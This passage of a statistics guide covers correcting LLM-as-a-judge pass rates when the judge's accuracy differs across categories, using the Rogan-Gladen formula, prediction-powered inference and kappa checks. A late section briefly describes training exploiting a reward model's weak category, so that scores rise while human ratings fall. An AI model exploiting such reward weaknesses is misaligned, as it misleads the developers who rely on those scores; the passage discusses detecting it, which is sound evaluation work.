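Showing that a difference is important requires the whole interval to lie beyond the margin, which is a stricter test than statistical significance. The interval for the difference between factual questions and instruction following is 1 to 21 points. It excludes zero but includes gaps both smaller and larger than the five-point margin, so we can't tell whether the difference is important, even before allowing for how this pair was chosen.

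Axelsson notes that medical researchers often present inconclusive results as support for non-inferiority or even equivalence. Resolving an inconclusive result can also take a lot more data. If Gemini 3 Flash's true gap between arts and lifestyle is 3.5 points, showing with 80% power that the gap is below five would take about 10,500 pairs in each domain, more than ten times as many as the benchmark has.

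## Using and reporting a judge whose accuracy is uneven

Because people cannot read every answer, developers often keep using a judge after a test finds that its accuracy is uneven or fails to rule that out. The uneven accuracy then distorts whatever they measure with the judge.

Suppose a developer uses a pass/fail judge to compare one model's answers in two categories, and 60% of the answers are good in both. The judge accepts 95% of good answers in each category. It rejects 90% of bad answers in the first category but only 70% in the second. The measured pass rates are

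0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69%

The model seems to be eight points better in the second category. With 1,000 answers in each category, the p-value for this false difference would be about 0.0002, and more answers would only lower it.

Comparing two models within one category is safer. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the better model still scores higher, but the measured gap is smaller than the true one. A true ten-point gap would appear as 8.5 points in the first category and 6.5 in the second, where the judge is less accurate.

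### Correcting the pass rate

Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge passes some answers correctly and others by mistake, so the measured pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). With each category's own error rates, the formula gives 60% for both the first category (0.51/0.85) and the second (0.39/0.65), so the false gap disappears.

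A developer with few human labels might pool the two categories to estimate the judge's error rates. The judge then appears to reject 80% of bad answers in both categories, and the corrected pass rates are 54.7% and 65.3%. Their average is right, but the gap between them has grown from eight points to almost eleven. The formula subtracts the same amount from both pass rates and then divides both by 0.75, which widens any gap between them, so the pooled correction is worse than no correction for comparing categories.

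The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers the developer wants to measure, though the share of good answers may differ between the two sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of an answer, or the type of prompt, could affect the error rates, and suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers. The error rates should also be estimated separately for each category.

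A shared correction can do much more damage than in the invented example. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models rather than two categories, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

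The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Fiedler estimated it at 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong result, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

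On mathematics questions, J did not differ significantly between the two models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, although the models were in fact almost level. As with accuracy, failing to find a difference in error rates does not show that the rates are close enough to pool.

### What the correction costs

The corrected pass rate is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge decides n answers, and people have labelled m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, then

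SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, intervals based on this formula contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied. But none of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough there to make the corrected estimate more precise than an average of the same number of human labels. A judge that recognizes good and bad answers equally well must be right on at least 85% of each to make the corrected estimate more precise, however many answers it judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate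 enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the pass rate without estimating the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For the second category in the example, it works like this:

1. The judge decides 1,000 answers and passes 690, or 69%.
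2. The developer draws another 200 answers at random from the same source. People pass 120 of them and the judge passes 138.
3. The judge's pass rate on these 200 answers is therefore nine percentage points too high.
4. Subtracting nine points from 69% gives 60%.

The standard error combines the uncertainty from both samples:

SE² = (variance of verdicts)/1,000 + (variance of judge minus human)/200

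The second term is small when the judge and the people usually agree. In the first category, the judge passes 122 of the 200 labelled answers and the people pass 120, so the correction is one point. Pooling the labels across categories would subtract five points from both pass rates and leave the false eight-point gap unchanged.

*PPI++* (2023) refines the method with a weight, λ:

θ = human pass rate + λ(judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

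Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *PPI++* chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight. The table shows what each method would give on average, with 95% intervals:

| Method | First category | Second category | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 61% ± 3.0 | 69% ± 2.9 | 8 ± 4.2 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 | 0 ± 9.6 |
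| Error-rate formula, separate rates | 60% ± 5.5 | 60% ± 8.4 | 0 ± 10.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% ± 4.8 | 60% ± 6.0 | 0 ± 7.6 |
| The same with the best λ | 60% ± 4.3 | 60% ± 5.3 | 0 ± 6.8 |

In the second category, the error-rate formula is less precise than the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples.

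The formula works better when the labels come from an older set of answers, provided that the judge's error rates have not changed since. Suppose 80% of the answers in that set were good. The judge would have passed 82% of them, so its pass rate would seem only two points too high. Prediction-powered inference would then lower 69% to 67%, while the formula would still give 60%. A developer who can label a random sample of current answers should use prediction-powered inference instead.

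### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people on a sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice by simulating biased judges scoring conditions that did not truly differ. On pass/fail verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement, still produced a significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

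On graded scores, the risk was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small, steady bias is easier to detect when a judge makes few random errors. The 37% rate depends on the biases and sample sizes in the simulation, so it does not apply to all judges with that kappa. The result still shows that a high kappa cannot justify testing raw verdicts.

Arawjo also gives an example with real essays by students learning English. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a sample. The raw model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). On a five-point scale, the models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays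 per topic, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

The correction was reliable when Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labelled essays. Only 3.7% of the repeats produced both a significant overall result and a significant difference between two topics.

Arawjo's Python package, *evalstats*, includes nine corrected tests. He advises at least 30 human labels per condition, and the package will not run a corrected test with fewer than 15. The labelled items must be a random sample, and the developer must not have used them to tune the judge. Thirty labels are the minimum for a trustworthy test, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In the second category of the invented example, 30 labels would give an interval of about ±13 points even with the best λ.

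The package does not yet have a corrected chi-square test for comparing pass rates. With plenty of labels in each category, a simple substitute is to calculate each corrected pass rate, θᵢ, and its standard error, SEᵢ, then add up

(θᵢ − θ̄)² / SEᵢ²

over the categories. Here θ̄ is the average of the corrected rates, weighted by 1/SEᵢ². If the true pass rates are equal, the sum roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories.

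### Responses to a weak category

The obvious response is to collect more human labels where the judge is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats this as a two-stage design in which the judge scores every answer and people then score a random sample. The sampling rate can differ between categories. Because the developer sets these rates, the estimate is valid even if the judge predicts human scores badly.

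In one of Kim's examples, a judge scores 500 answers in each of two categories. Its scores explain 80% of the variance in human scores in one category and 30% in the other. To estimate the overall average as precisely as 200 human scores would, the best design needs 33 human scores in the first category and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is only 7%. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, and the saving falls to about 2% when the judge explains 60% of the variance in one category and 30% in the other.

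These savings apply to the overall average. A developer who wants the estimate for each category to be as precise as one from 100 human scores needs about 24 human scores in the first category and 74 in the second, which is only slightly more in total. That allocation is usually better when the developer cares about each category separately.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) also corrects each group separately and collects more labels where the judge's errors vary more. On one set of summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone. The groups were based on the judge's own scores, so dividing answers by subject might help less. In the pass/fail example, correcting each group separately matters much more than the exact allocation of labels.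 Moving from an even split to 165 and 235 would narrow the interval for the gap only from ±7.6 to ±7.5 points.

A developer can also use a different judge in each category, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro for mathematics and PGRM for detecting off-topic answers. This can raise accuracy considerably, but the judges may differ in leniency, so pass rates in different categories still need separate corrections. The developer should choose the judges on one set of labelled items and measure their error rates on another. Otherwise, a judge that did best partly by chance will look more accurate than it is.

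Reporting results only by category takes little work and prevents the mix of categories from determining the overall figure. But it doesn't correct the figure for each category. The second category's pass rate would still appear as 69% instead of 60%, and readers would probably compare it with the first category's 61%.

Excluding a category makes sense when the judge's verdicts there provide almost no information, as with Gemma's biology answers. Arawjo suggests giving up on a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is below about 0.2, and aiming for at least 0.4. In the pass/fail example, the squared correlation is 0.73 in the first category and 0.47 in the second, so the judge is useful in both. If a developer excludes a category, the overall result no longer covers it, and the report should state this prominently. People can still evaluate a sample of the excluded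 answers.

### When a reward model trains another model

Uneven accuracy may do more harm in training than in measurement, because training makes a model more likely to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model is 50% accurate on some category of answer pairs, it gives little consistent direction there, and if it is 20% accurate, it usually rewards the worse answer.

Some reward models do have weaknesses this severe. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the sound answer 74% of the time overall, but only 21% of the time when the flawed answer lacked appropriate caveats in areas such as law and compliance. The 21% figure comes from 70 pairs, but even the top of its 95% interval, 32%, is well below chance.

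This shows which behavior the reward model would reinforce, but not how much training would increase it. The increase also depends on how often the model in training produces answers without caveats.

Zang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their training experiment, less robust reward models tended to produce worse models. But the experiment was small, and the weaknesses involved changes such as typing errors and translation, not subject categories. Malik and colleagues found a link within mathematics, but only for picking the best of 16 finished answers, which exploits a reward model's weaknesses less than training does. Together, these results make it likely that a reward model's weaknesses carry over into training, but they are weak evidence about how much damage low accuracy in one category does.

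Improving a judge's accuracy in one category can reduce it in another. Liu and colleagues adjusted the final step of a reward model, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score, to make the score less sensitive to features linked to particular flaws. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21 points on average. On the hard items of RM-Bench, the same adjustment raised GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on chat from 32% to 64% but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 36% to 29%. A developer should therefore retest every category on new items after a repair.

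During training, people can also label a random sample of the model's answers in the weak category at regular intervals. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the human ratings stay flat or fall, training is probably exploiting the weakness.

### A worked report

A report on a judge should state the judge's exact version and prompt, how the tester sampled the items, and who or what supplied the reference labels. If the report also includes results that depend on the judge, Fiedler recommends stating whether those results are raw or corrected, whether different models share a correction, and what the judge's error rates and J are, with intervals.

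For the 800-item example, with four pairs per prompt and a ten-point margin fixed in advance, the main paragraph could read:

> We tested the judge on 800 pairs of answers, 200 in each of four categories that we chose before seeing any verdicts. Each category had 50 prompts with four pairs each. The judge picked the better answer in 176 pairs on factual questions (88%, 95% interval 80% to 93%), 168 in mathematics (84%, 76% to 90%), 170 in safety (85%, 77% to 91%) and 154 in instruction following (77%, 68% to 84%). These intervals allow for shared prompts, with an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.3 and a design effect of 1.9. The overall chi-square statistic was 9.44 on three degrees of freedom before the Rao-Scott correction (p = 0.024) and 4.97 after it (p = 0.17). Correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 would give p-values of 0.12 and 0.23. No category differed significantly from the others after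 Holm's correction (smallest p = 0.15, for instruction following). The largest gap, between factual questions and instruction following, was 11 points (90% interval 2.5 to 19.5, not adjusted for choosing the largest gap), so the judge did not pass the equivalence test, for which we had set a margin of ten points in advance. We have therefore not shown either that accuracy differs between categories or that it is equal to within ten points. Until we have tested more prompts, we will report a separate win rate for each category and correct it with human labels from that category.
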